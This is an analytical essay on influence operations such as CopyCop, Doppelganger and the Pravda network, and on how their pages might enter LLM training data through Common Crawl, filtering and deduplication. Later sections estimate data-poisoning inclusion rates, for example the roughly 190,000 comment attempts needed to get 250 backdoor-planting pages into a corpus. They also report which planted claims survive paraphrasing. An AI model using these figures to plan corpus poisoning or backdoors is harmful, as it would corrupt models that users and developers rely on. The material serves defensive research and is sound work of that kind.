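CopyCop's operators use language models to rewrite real journalism. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), a report from a US security company, identifies twelve sites with names such as the Miami Chronicle and the Boston Times. By March 2024 the sites had published more than 19,000 articles, with uploads about once an hour. The operators took stories from outlets including Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper *La Croix*, and used a language model to translate them and add a political slant.

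The operators exposed what they were doing by publishing some of their instructions to the language model. More than 90 articles on one site included a request to rewrite the text from a conservative position and against the Macron government. Another article ended with a note that its tone was cynical about NATO and that it presented Russia and Donald Trump positively.

The operation kept adding sites after it was exposed. Recorded Future published its findings on May 9, 2024, and reported in a follow-up that June that the operators had registered 120 new sites between May 10 and May 12. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 further sites in the first nine months of 2025. At least 141 of them posed as French media outlets. Others belonged to an invented fact-checking organisation that published in languages including Turkish,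 Ukrainian and Swahili.

The company considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016, runs the network. It also believes that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and a Moscow institute called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise support him. Dougan has acknowledged owning some of the early sites but denied that they were part of a Russian operation. He probably generates the articles on his own servers, using versions of Meta's Llama 3 without its safety training. These models are small and often fail to follow instructions correctly, and one article includes a generated request for clarification.

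Most of CopyCop's output doesn't push a specific false claim. Of 35 sites for American readers that Recorded Future found in April 2025, only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or attracted mentions on social media. The other 29 had only republished reworded news. The company thinks this material makes the sites look like real outlets until the operators need one of them. A count of 19,000 articles therefore doesn't show how often the network repeated a lie. The articles do have a consistent slant, which a model could in principle absorb, but a slant is harder to measure than a false claim.

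A fabricated story can start as a single article and gain many copies through other networks. In June 2025, two CopyCop sites claimed that leaked NATO intelligence showed Russia preparing an enormous attack on Ukraine. A channel of InfoDefense, another pro-Russian network, repeated the story, and then a Pravda site did too.

### Doppelgänger and Project 2026

Doppelgänger, which StopFake also calls Reliable Recent News, imitates the design of real media. Its operators built fake websites for newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel*, at addresses slightly different from the real ones, and published articles there that the newspapers had never run. The operators include the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, British and EU sanctions. In 2024 the US Justice Department linked the agency to a campaign, directed by the Russian government, that impersonated media outlets and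 government bodies.

Such a clone can fool a reader who recognises the logo and layout. The imitation has much less effect in training data, because extraction software strips the layout and keeps the article. Deduplication would not remove the article, since its text is new. Doppelgänger's operators were evidently interested in human readers, because they used Keitaro, a program that directs and counts visitors. CopyCop's operators used a similar program, Matomo.

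The Social Design Agency's more recent plans mention AI. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report, examines 73 leaked files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. Several describe Project 2026, a programme in which the agency would build its own reference sites, media outlets and think tanks so that it controlled some of the sources that search engines and chatbots draw on.

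A proposal for Armenia, dated two months before the country's June 2026 election, described a site cloned from Wikipedia. Editors would watch which pages attracted the most readers and add links and blocks of text favourable to Russia. They would also accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. The proposal called for hosting the site in Turkey, to hide the Russian connection, and forecast 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

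A planning document for Germany, dated January 15, reported 200,000 finished web pages. It set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. The document does not name the sites, so outsiders cannot check the figure. If the German site is also a copy of Wikipedia, the number of pages is a poor measure of the amount of propaganda, because an encyclopedia can be copied quickly. At 100 articles a month, the editors would change 1,200 in a year, or 0.6% of the pages. Deduplication would probably remove most of the unaltered copies, though it might keep an edited article in place of the original.

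The agency had at least begun some of this work. Bloomberg found three sites, registered in January 2026, with pages about Armenia copied from Russian-language Wikipedia. One page omitted references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. A "World Center for Strategic Studies" summarised a paper presented at a French institute and added a conclusion that was not in the paper, that Europe faced a political and economic crisis.

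Most of the leaked files have no logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that they believed the files were genuine. The reporters also used old internet address records, which would be difficult to forge, to confirm that 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots existed.

The files also connect the agency to CopyCop's stories. In May 2025 a CopyCop site claimed that Nikol Pashinyan, Armenia's prime minister, had spent French aid money on a villa in Marseille. One of the leaked case studies covers a false story about Pashinyan buying a villa in France and reports 10.6 million views for it, including 2 million from posts by 17 "project contractors". The agency may only have been tracking and promoting another group's work, but the two operations are not entirely separate.

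Russia has also openly copied Wikipedia. Ruwiki, which began in 2023, copied existing articles and changed those on subjects important to the Kremlin. It describes the 2022 massacre in Bucha as a "provocation". A lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, told Bloomberg that such copies seldom succeed for long because they lack enough editors to keep them current. That matters less if the purpose is to get altered pages into a crawl rather than to keep regular readers, because a crawler can collect outdated pages.

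Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, is more worried about smaller languages than about English. AI companies may have too few specialists who can recognise manipulative sources in those languages. That would make Armenian a more promising target than German, although the documents describe projects for both Armenia and Germany.

### Content farms and paid recommendations

Commercial networks attract less political attention than Russian ones, but there are far more of them. NewsGuard counts what it calls AI content farms, which it defines as sites that publish a lot of machine-written text with little human oversight, look like ordinary news sites and don't disclose their use of AI. It began with 49 sites in seven languages in May 2023, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. By March 2026 the count was 3,006 sites in 16 languages, according to *Tracking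 AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues. La Región's *La mentira ya trabaja a tres turnos* (2026) reports that it had reached 3,749 by June.

Some of the recent growth may reflect better detection. NewsGuard now works with Pangram Labs, whose software flags sites with a large share of AI-written text for human analysts to review, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*.

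NewsGuard's latest count is probably far too low. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French news site Next, has found more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, plus about 1,500 in English, though NewsGuard's stricter criteria may account for part of the difference. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes how Manach's list grew from about 75 sites in May 2024 to 1,000 in February 2025. Manach attributes more than three quarters of the sites to fewer than 300 publishers, some of whom run hundreds of domains, so thousands of apparently separate outlets may belong to a few hundred businesses.

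Many of the publishers specialise in search optimisation. Their first target was Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles on phones, and several have earned millions from it. In the summer of 2025, AI-generated sites made up almost a fifth of the thousand sites that Discover recommended most. The money comes largely from automated advertising, in which an intermediary places the ads and the advertiser may not know where they appear. Publishers earn more as they add pages and attract visits, whether or not the articles are true.

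The publishers also have a commercial reason to reword what they copy. Manach told Jordaan that the sites translate foreign articles or paraphrase French ones to avoid accusations of "duplicate content". More than 40 French media companies took legal action against one site that was plagiarising about 6,000 articles a day. The spammers who used The Best Spinner a decade earlier had similar reasons for rewording text. Such rewording may also get a text past the deduplication of training data, even if the publisher does not intend it to.

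Most of these articles restate real news, so their main effect on a corpus would be to add more versions of reports already in it. But Sadeghi and colleagues point out that content farms are also often the first to publish false claims about companies, health and politicians. Other farms may then rewrite these claims, because farms copy from one another as well as from newspapers. The result can look like a coordinated campaign even when no one planned it.

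Other businesses profit more directly from what a text recommends. An affiliate site publishes reviews or lists of the "best" products and takes a commission when a reader buys through its links, so it has a reason to favour the products that pay most. A company that pays to distribute a press release gets its own description of a product onto many domains at once. These copies may make up a large part of all the text about an ordinary product. A new brand of air purifier, for example, may have only a few independent reviews, whereas a false claim about a famous politician appears among thousands of other articles about that person.

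Companies can now also pay for help in appearing in chatbots' answers, a service called generative engine optimisation (GEO), by analogy with search engine optimisation. It ranges from making a product page easier for software to read to publishing recommendations that hide who paid for them. Jordaan describes content farms that now target AI search as well as Google Discover. The American Sunlight Project distinguishes the growing GEO industry from propaganda because it regards the industry's intent as benign. That's fair for a company that improves its own website, but less convincing for one that orders fifty fake independent reviews, because it is using a propagandist's method on a different subject.

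Paid promotion probably works mainly through search rather than training data. A client who pays every month will want results within weeks, which is realistic for retrieval but not for training. The client can also check the result by asking the chatbot the question a customer would ask. Someone trying to influence training data may have to wait a year for the next model, and would still struggle to show which pages had made a difference.

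### Who the Pravda sites are for

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing and duplicating narratives online to influence language models. In its report on the Pravda network, the group argues that the sites are probably meant for automated systems, largely because they don't appear to be meant for people. The sites have no search function, their pictures overlap the text, and scrolling often fails. Almost nobody visits them, and the operators do little to attract an audience, yet the operators keep adding sites and languages.

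As supporting evidence, they add that the operators optimised the sites for search engines, which shows an interest in automated readers, and that the first of the five western domains dates from February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

The timing is weak evidence that the network was built to influence chatbots. VIGINUM had already traced similar sites, with a similar layout and copied content, back to 2013. The 41 sites for Ukrainian cities went up between April and December 2022, so most of their planning must have predated ChatGPT. The network's expansion into western languages fits the course of the war at least as well as it fits the history of chatbots. Its basic design can't have been a response to ChatGPT, though its operators could have later started using it to influence chatbots.

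The poor design of the sites is also weak evidence that they were built for crawlers. A crawler gains nothing from a missing search box or a picture in the wrong place. These faults show that the operators put little effort into pleasing readers, but a cheap automated system would probably produce the same faults. The same operators left video titles in Russian even on social media accounts meant for French and German audiences.

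The operators may also have a more ordinary reason to publish so much, which is to appear in search results. VIGINUM found that the French site did not rank well for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but could come first for unusual ones. In October 2023 it was Google's top result for the French words for "leader", "Palestine" and "trade union". A network that covers thousands of minor events has many chances to publish the only article on one of them. Visitors who arrive this way read a single page and leave, so a bad home page does the operator little harm. If this was the plan, the low traffic suggests that it has mostly failed. But many chatbots also rely on search engines, so the same articles could reach both human readers and chatbots.

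Some of the copying may be meant to evade sanctions. The EU restricts Russian state media such as RT and Sputnik, and both Aksyonova and DFRLab note that republishing the outlets' material on other sites can keep it available. This would explain why the network copies so much official content and why it needs so many domains.

Content farms are run for advertising revenue, but that motive doesn't explain this network. Even at $10 per thousand visits, its site for the United States would have earned less than $10 in December 2024.

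Another possible explanation is that the operators are paid or judged by volume. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor who has to report a number would find it much easier to produce and count articles and sites than to win readers, and might also welcome reports that its network is corrupting chatbots. This explanation fits the Pravda network's high output and small audience well, but no one has published a contract or a set of targets for the network, so it remains a conjecture.

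Alyukov and colleagues tested several chatbots and attributed the few references to Pravda sites to data voids, subjects on which little reliable text exists. Their main argument is about effects, and the result could also fit a failed attempt at grooming. Likewise, if a chatbot did repeat a claim from the network, that would not show why the operators had published it. Lawfare similarly distinguishes false stories that reach AI systems as a side effect of spreading widely from deliberate attempts to corrupt those systems.

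DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), which found the network's pages in Common Crawl, calls the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of some language models. That seems too confident. Influencing models is a plausible aim, but the American Sunlight Project presents it as one of several that could coexist, including saturating the web and exploiting people's tendency to believe what they have heard several times. Most of these aims would explain the number of pages and their poor quality about equally well.

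Statements by the people involved are better evidence of intent. The Decoder, citing NewsGuard's research, reports that Dougan told a conference in Moscow that material favourable to Russia has more influence on the training of future AI when it is more varied. This shows that at least one propagandist had thought of influencing models through published text. At a Moscow event in January 2025, Dougan complained that existing models were bad at promoting Russian news and said he had asked TASS for articles so that he could adapt some models himself. The purpose of that plan was to get a better writing tool, not to influence other companies' chatbots. Dougan runs CopyCop, so his statements are only indirect evidence about the Pravda network.

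### What the leaked plans add

The Project 2026 files are written evidence that a Kremlin contractor wanted to affect what chatbots say. They do not settle the argument over the Pravda network, which a different company built, but they make it harder to dismiss grooming as a worry only western researchers have.

It is less clear what the agency meant by "training" six AI platforms a month. An outside contractor cannot train a commercial model, and developers do not collect new pretraining data from the web and release a new model every month. The agency could have meant publishing pages for chatbots to find through search, or having employees paste edited articles into chatbots and count each chatbot as trained, which would have little or no effect on anyone else's answers. A monthly target makes more sense for either of these than for pretraining, but someone may simply have chosen the number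 to satisfy a client.

The agency had reasons to produce impressive numbers. Its documents include performance targets, case studies, and chats in which a Kremlin official discusses funding and approvals. One assessment lists 86 million views for a false story about President Zelensky buying apartments in Dubai, including 10 million supplied by the agency's own contractors. Social media platforms count views, whereas the German plan reports finished pages and sets work targets but includes no measurement of whether a chatbot's answers changed.

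The results that outsiders could check were modest. The hosting company suspended the three Armenian sites on June 9, 2026, about five months after they were registered. Pashinyan won that month's election decisively after the agency had spent months attacking him.

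## From published page to training corpus: crawling and filtering

In its plan for Germany, the Social Design Agency reported 200,000 finished web pages. A page can affect a model's weights only if a crawler saves it and the developer's filters keep it. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a page was crawled, because Common Crawl is searchable. It is harder to check whether a page passed the filters, since most companies publish neither their filters nor the filtered text.

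### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl rarely copies a whole website. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the collection as a sample of the web, with a random selection of pages from each site. In reply to a question from Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel explained that the crawler takes a separate sample from each registered domain. The size of the sample depends on the domain's rank by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close it is to other domains through links:

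$$H(v)=\sum_{u\neq v}\frac{1}{d(v,u)}$$

Here $d(v,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path between domain $v$ and another domain $u$. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score, and a domain two links away adds 1/2.

If an operator sets up 200 cloned sites that all link to one another, and no other site links to them, each has a harmonic centrality score of 199. If an outside site then links to one of the clones, and a million domains are two links away from that site, those domains are three links away from the clone and add about 333,000 to its score. Links among the clones add very little by comparison. For this reason, Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* calls harmonic centrality harder to manipulate with spam pages than PageRank, the link-based measure that made Google's search engine successful.

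Other sites do link to the Pravda network. DFRLab counted 1,907 links on Wikipedia, and ISD's *link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro russia pravda network* describes others. The Wikipedia links may raise the network's rank less than their number suggests, because Wikipedia marks its external links "nofollow", which asks crawlers to ignore them, and Common Crawl says it honours this request.

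The crawler's list of addresses comes from earlier crawls, from a small crawl run just before each main one, and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. Nagel (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, adds that Common Crawl limits the number of addresses it keeps for each site based on the site's rank. An operator who publishes ten times as many articles on one domain therefore won't get ten times as many into the crawl.

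A single release can also understate how much Common Crawl holds from a site. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler revisits pages less often if they seldom change, so a site's older articles may be missing from the latest release but present in earlier ones.

### Publishers that turn crawlers away

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so its contents also depend on which publishers allow its crawler. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. In September 2023, only 23% of the reputable sites had done so. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites now bar Common Crawl's crawler.

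The gap may be somewhat smaller than the sites' robots.txt files suggest, because some sites block AI crawlers without listing them there. The researchers found that 9.8% of misinformation sites blocked both of the Anthropic crawlers they tested, although hardly any of those sites mentioned the crawlers in robots.txt. Among reputable sites, 16.9% blocked both.

The change is visible in the FineWeb corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) extracted every FineWeb page from outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, and separated editorially independent outlets, such as the BBC, from controlled ones, such as RT. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the increase came after mid-2024, when independent publishers opted out of crawling and their page count fell several-fold,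 while the count for controlled outlets changed far less. These figures apply 2025 ratings to every year, which makes Voice of America a controlled outlet throughout. With 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

State media's overall share of English FineWeb fell from 0.36% to 0.19% over the same period. Its share is much larger in languages with little other text. State outlets supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual companion and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets. This supports Katerina Sedova's worry about smaller languages, at least with regard to the supply of text.

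Some developers honor publishers' opt-outs even for text that crawlers have already collected. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data for Apertus, an open Swiss model whose developers removed all data from sites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025. This probably removes a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation.

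### What extraction and filtering keep

Common Crawl saves the source code that a server sends but doesn't run JavaScript, which many sites use to load their text after the page opens. The archived page may therefore lack its article. If the text is there, extraction software has to recognise it as content. A language filter then sorts the pages. The Olmo developers kept a page only if a classifier gave it at least a 65% probability of being English and it contained at least two very common English words.

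Quality classifiers are harder to describe because which text they score highly depends on the examples used to train them. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the one from the DataComp-LM project, whose corpus is called DCLM. Its developers wanted more text like example exchanges for training chatbots and popular answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations, so they trained the classifier to distinguish these from random web pages.

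For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, developers had a language model grade sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those grades. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* that such classifiers score pages on style as well as substance.

The choice of classifier affects both what enters a corpus and what a model learns from it. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style questions, while models trained on DCLM did better on two tests of everyday reasoning. The SmolLM2 developers then mixed the two corpora, so a page that one classifier had rejected could still enter the training data if the other had accepted it.

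Neither classifier checks whether a page is true. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, searched part of a version of FineWeb-Edu for "vaccines cause autism". The top results included several pages explaining that vaccines don't cause autism, but also one headed "Japanese Data Show Vaccines Cause Autism".

Code offers a clearer test because a program either works or doesn't. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed faulty material to crawlers. Two thirds of its code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of them passed a public set of filters for code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub.

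News reports copied by the Pravda network don't look much like lessons or helpful forum answers, so these classifiers probably remove a lot of them, whether true or false. To exclude the network in particular, a developer has to block its addresses, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports doing for a European model.

### DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl

In April 2026, DFRLab published an audit of Common Crawl. Its researchers searched the archive for material from Russian and Chinese influence operations, then tested whether a model could reproduce some of it. They used a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because post-training can hide what a model has memorised. They gave it the opening of an article and compared its continuation with the original. The model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023.

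| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No useful test, since most articles are newer than the model |
| "Reliable Russian News", part of Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing |
| RT article on US "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
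| Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that spread state media | Pages without their article text | Nothing |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Pages with their text | One release almost word for word, and some companies' contact details |

The Pravda figures show that a propaganda site can go from almost no presence in Common Crawl to a substantial one within a year. DFRLab thinks the crawler probably came to treat the domain as more valuable, which would fit the way Common Crawl sets sample sizes. The site's sitemap also made its articles easy to find, but it is weak evidence that the operators had AI in mind, since ordinary news sites publish sitemaps too. The site was growing much faster than its archived portion, so Common Crawl had apparently not collected most of its articles.

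The audit doesn't support DFRLab's confidence that 40,000 pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A single Common Crawl release has about 2 billion pages, and 40,000 is 0.002% of that. If the pages got through filtering at the average rate in *Olmo 3*, about one in eighty, 500 would reach the final corpus. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the network's pages are not typical.

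Russia's openly state-run outlets contribute far more than the Pravda sites. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from these outlets in FineWeb, after filtering. That is about 200 times the number of Pravda articles that DFRLab found before any filtering, though it includes repeats because FineWeb's developers removed duplicates only within each crawl. The Pravda sites copy much of their content from outlets of this kind, so a model may already have learned the same claims from the originals. The copies could make up a larger share of the text on a rare claim or in a small language.

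The RT result is good evidence that the article's text was in Llama's training data, but it doesn't show where the text came from. DFRLab attributes the completion to the 17 captures in Common Crawl, but Meta removes duplicates before training and may have kept only one. Other sites could have republished the article, and Meta may have obtained it from a source other than Common Crawl.

The press release is a clearer example of the same problem, because Llama could have learned its wording even if no developer used the Glassbridge copy. China's state broadcaster CGTN issued the release to promote a documentary about the Iraq War, and PR Newswire, which distributes press releases to news outlets, also carried it.

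The failed completions are also ambiguous. A model can train on a page without memorising its wording, so Llama might have trained on all 10,000 "Reliable Russian News" pages and still failed the test. The test therefore can't establish that Meta's filters removed the pages, though DFRLab is right that pages archived in Common Crawl don't necessarily end up in a training corpus. The Glassbridge case has a simpler explanation. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, and DFRLab's researchers found no article text in the several archived pages they checked.

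These tests all used one model, roughly two generations behind the leading ones, and only a few kinds of material. A better test would compare this material with ordinary news articles of the same age and with a similar number of copies. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether Llama's completion of the RT article was unusual.

DFRLab's announcement that training data "has already been compromised" is therefore justified in the case of RT, a well-known outlet whose articles anyone would expect to find in such data. For cloned sites, the audit shows only that Common Crawl collects their pages, not that any model has trained on them.

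### Searching finished corpora for Pravda pages

Searching a filtered corpus directly would avoid guesswork about memorisation. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, checked 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 against a list of 306 domains associated with the Pravda network. Nearly 2 million documents from 2024 matched.

That number is almost certainly much too high. The matches begin in 2013, and about a third are in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. *Pravda* is also the name of a Slovak daily newspaper, and *Ukrainska Pravda* is one of Ukraine's best-known news sites, so the list probably included ordinary journalism. In a footnote, Brandizzi estimates that only 2.68% of the matching documents were hardcore propaganda. If that share held in 2024, about 53,000 of that year's matches would be hardcore propaganda. The language analysis left out English because including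 it would have taken too much computing.

Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a filtered corpus from the chip company NVIDIA, and found 21,998 matching documents in its high-quality part and 6,920 in its low-quality part. Relative to the size of each part, the domains were about fifteen times as common in the high-quality text. Brandizzi suggests that filters have difficulty detecting subtle propaganda, but if many of the matches came from real newspapers, a quality filter would have been right to rate them highly. The search shows that pages from domains on the list can pass modern filters, but not how many of those pages belonged to the propaganda network.

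Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built a full-text index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus. Searching an index like this for the Pravda network's addresses, after removing the ordinary newspapers from the list, would give a much more reliable count. The team's earlier report on indexing FineWeb mentions the network as a reason for such work, but its example searches are for slurs, obscenities and common misinformation phrases.

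### Estimating the chance of inclusion

Early work on poisoning web-scale datasets mostly avoided the problem of getting content included by targeting sources that developers were already known to use. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which users had to download the images themselves. Some of the domains had expired, and anyone who bought one could control what later users downloaded from it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of either of two large datasets this way at about $60.

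The researchers also considered Wikipedia, which developers usually obtain as a periodic snapshot. An editor may undo a malicious change within minutes, but a snapshot taken during those minutes will still contain it.

We can't learn much about cloned sites from either method. A new site is not on anyone's list of sources, and Common Crawl stores a page's text when it crawls the page, so a later change of owner doesn't alter the stored copy. Wikipedia is also a small target, making up 0.067% of the documents in *Olmo 3*'s training corpus, according to Graf and colleagues.

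Graf and colleagues wanted to know what happens to text planted across ordinary websites. They studied comments that an attacker posts on other people's pages, and named their method HalfLife. It calculates the inclusion probability, the chance that a page the attacker tries to alter ends up in the final corpus with the planted text in it:

$$P(\text{include})=P(\text{injectable})\times P(\text{captured})\times P(\text{not filtered})$$

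Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. To estimate the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages with short invented questions and answers, then ran the copies through the extraction software and filters used for *Olmo 3*. The planted text, which was never posted on real sites, survived extraction on 71.9% of pages.

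Three sets of filters followed. General rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the remaining pages, the English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together they kept 5.5%. The inclusion probability is then

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

or 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in another experiment, would need about 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts.

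Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. But their 3.4% figure includes every page that has comments, and only about 23% of those pages accept comments from someone without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and they survived filtering as often as the others, the number of attempts would rise above 800,000. Moderators and spam filters would raise it further. The estimate also relies on one developer's filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or more lenient.

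To reach 0.13% of Common Crawl, an attacker would have to post successfully on every page in it that has comments. The researchers point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the Olmo corpus, but this comparison makes the threat sound larger than it is.

### Pages on an operator's own sites

The first factor in the HalfLife formula covers getting text onto someone else's page. An operator can put anything on its own site, so for cloned sites that factor is 1. If the other two factors stayed the same, the inclusion probability would be about 4%, and an operator would need to publish only about 6,300 poisoned pages to get 250 into the training corpus.

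There are good reasons not to trust that figure. Graf and colleagues sampled pages that were already in Common Crawl, so their estimate leaves out the chance that a crawler collects the page in the first place. For a new site with few links, this could be the hardest stage of all. A calculation for an operator's own pages needs it as a separate factor:

$$P(\text{include})=P(\text{crawled})\times P(\text{extracted})\times P(\text{not filtered})$$

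Extraction would probably work better for cloned pages than it did for planted comments, because the planted text is the main article. Filtering could remove a larger or smaller share of them. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, and filters were applied to the whole page, the rest of which somebody else had written. Pages with their original comments survived filtering only slightly more often than pages with planted ones, at 7.2%, so the outcome depended mostly on the host page. A cloned page has to pass on its own text, and it may come from a blocklisted domain.

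Deduplication also matters more for clones. It removed none of the planted comments, presumably because each was on a different page, but it would catch many copies of the same article. The English filter probably matters less for an operator who writes in English. More than half of the pages that reached it failed, but many of those were probably in other languages.

Crawler traps provide the closest thing to a direct measurement. Some site owners run them to waste AI crawlers' time by serving an endless series of machine-generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three addresses where people ran traps or similar tools. When the researchers ran trap output through public filters for training data, 16.4% of it passed. One trap page is in the published version of FineWeb.

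This confirms that text from an operator's own site can end up in a corpus that developers use. The 16.4% figure is hard to apply to propaganda or content farms, though, because trap pages are often close to nonsense, while a cloned site usually has readable text taken from real articles. That text should be more likely than a trap page to pass fluency filters, but also more likely to be removed by deduplication. A useful estimate for the Pravda network would have to start with a complete list of its published addresses and follow those pages through crawling, extraction and filtering.

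### When developers rewrite the text

After filtering, some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which gives them more good text to train on. Graf and colleagues simulated this step by planting several kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting destroyed most of the backdoors. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and one attack's trigger phrase survived in 6.7%. But claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, including claims like these, whereas a trigger phrase looks like a mistake to be cleaned up.

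Rewriting spun text could even help the operator by removing the odd synonyms that show it was spun. If a developer trains on both the original page and the rewritten one, the claim appears twice, in different words.

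## How repetition teaches a model a claim

Suppose several hundred versions of a false claim have passed a developer's filters, and nothing else in the corpus contradicts them. Whether the finished model will state the claim depends on how much training on each version changes the model and how much of that change remains when training ends.

Training software adjusts the model's weights once per batch of text. When a batch contains the claim, the adjustment makes the claim's wording slightly more probable. The next batches contain millions of tokens about other things, and learning from them changes the same weights, because no weights are reserved for a single claim. These changes undo part of the gain, even if no later text denies the claim.

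Researchers usually track the logarithm of a statement's probability, which turns repeated multiplication into addition. If each of twenty encounters with a claim adds a lasting 0.1 to the natural logarithm, the total gain is 2, and the probability rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A probability of one in 10,000 would rise to about one in 1,350. Repetition can therefore have a large measurable effect on a model that still almost never states the claim.

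### Invented facts in OLMo's training

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked these gains and losses step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They used OLMo, an earlier family of models from the developers of Olmo 3. Because the developers had published checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) and the data that came next, the researchers could resume the original training run with their own text added.

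The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted 40 of the descriptions into training once, another 40 ten times verbatim, and the last 40 ten times in different words each time. Repeated insertions were 100 training steps apart, and each step processed about 4 million tokens. After the insertions, training continued on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

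The researchers measured what the model had learned by recording the log probability it assigned to the final words of sentences about each invented subject. Some sentences came straight from the inserted text, some paraphrased it, and some combined information from several parts of it. One test measured the probability of "Zorgon's leadership" at the end of a sentence about political reform on Mars.

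The measure of immediate gain, which the researchers call effectivity, is the rise in log probability from just before an encounter to its highest point in the next 50 steps. Their measure of retention is the share of the total gain that is left $t$ steps after the last peak:

$$R(t)=\frac{\ell(\text{peak}+t)-\ell(\text{before})}{\ell(\text{peak})-\ell(\text{before})}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log probability of the tested words, and "before" means before the first insertion. A value of 1 means the whole gain remains, and 0 means none of it does.

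Every encounter produced a jump followed by a decline. The jump was largest for sentences copied from the inserted text and smallest for those that combined several parts of it. The first encounter had the largest effect, and the effect changed little from the second encounter to the tenth. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each encounter than one with 1 billion, but the gain was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion.

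Verbatim copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases did, even on the paraphrased test sentences. But those gains also faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups had reached similar levels. The researchers found that retention falls in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

$$\Delta R\approx -a\log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

The decay constant $a$ is larger when forgetting is faster. For sentences copied from the inserted text, it came out as follows:

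| Model and tokens before the insertions | Ten verbatim copies | Ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 170 billion tokens | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 7 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 7 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 billion parameters, 494 billion tokens | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 7 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens, smaller batches | 0.31 | 0.31 |

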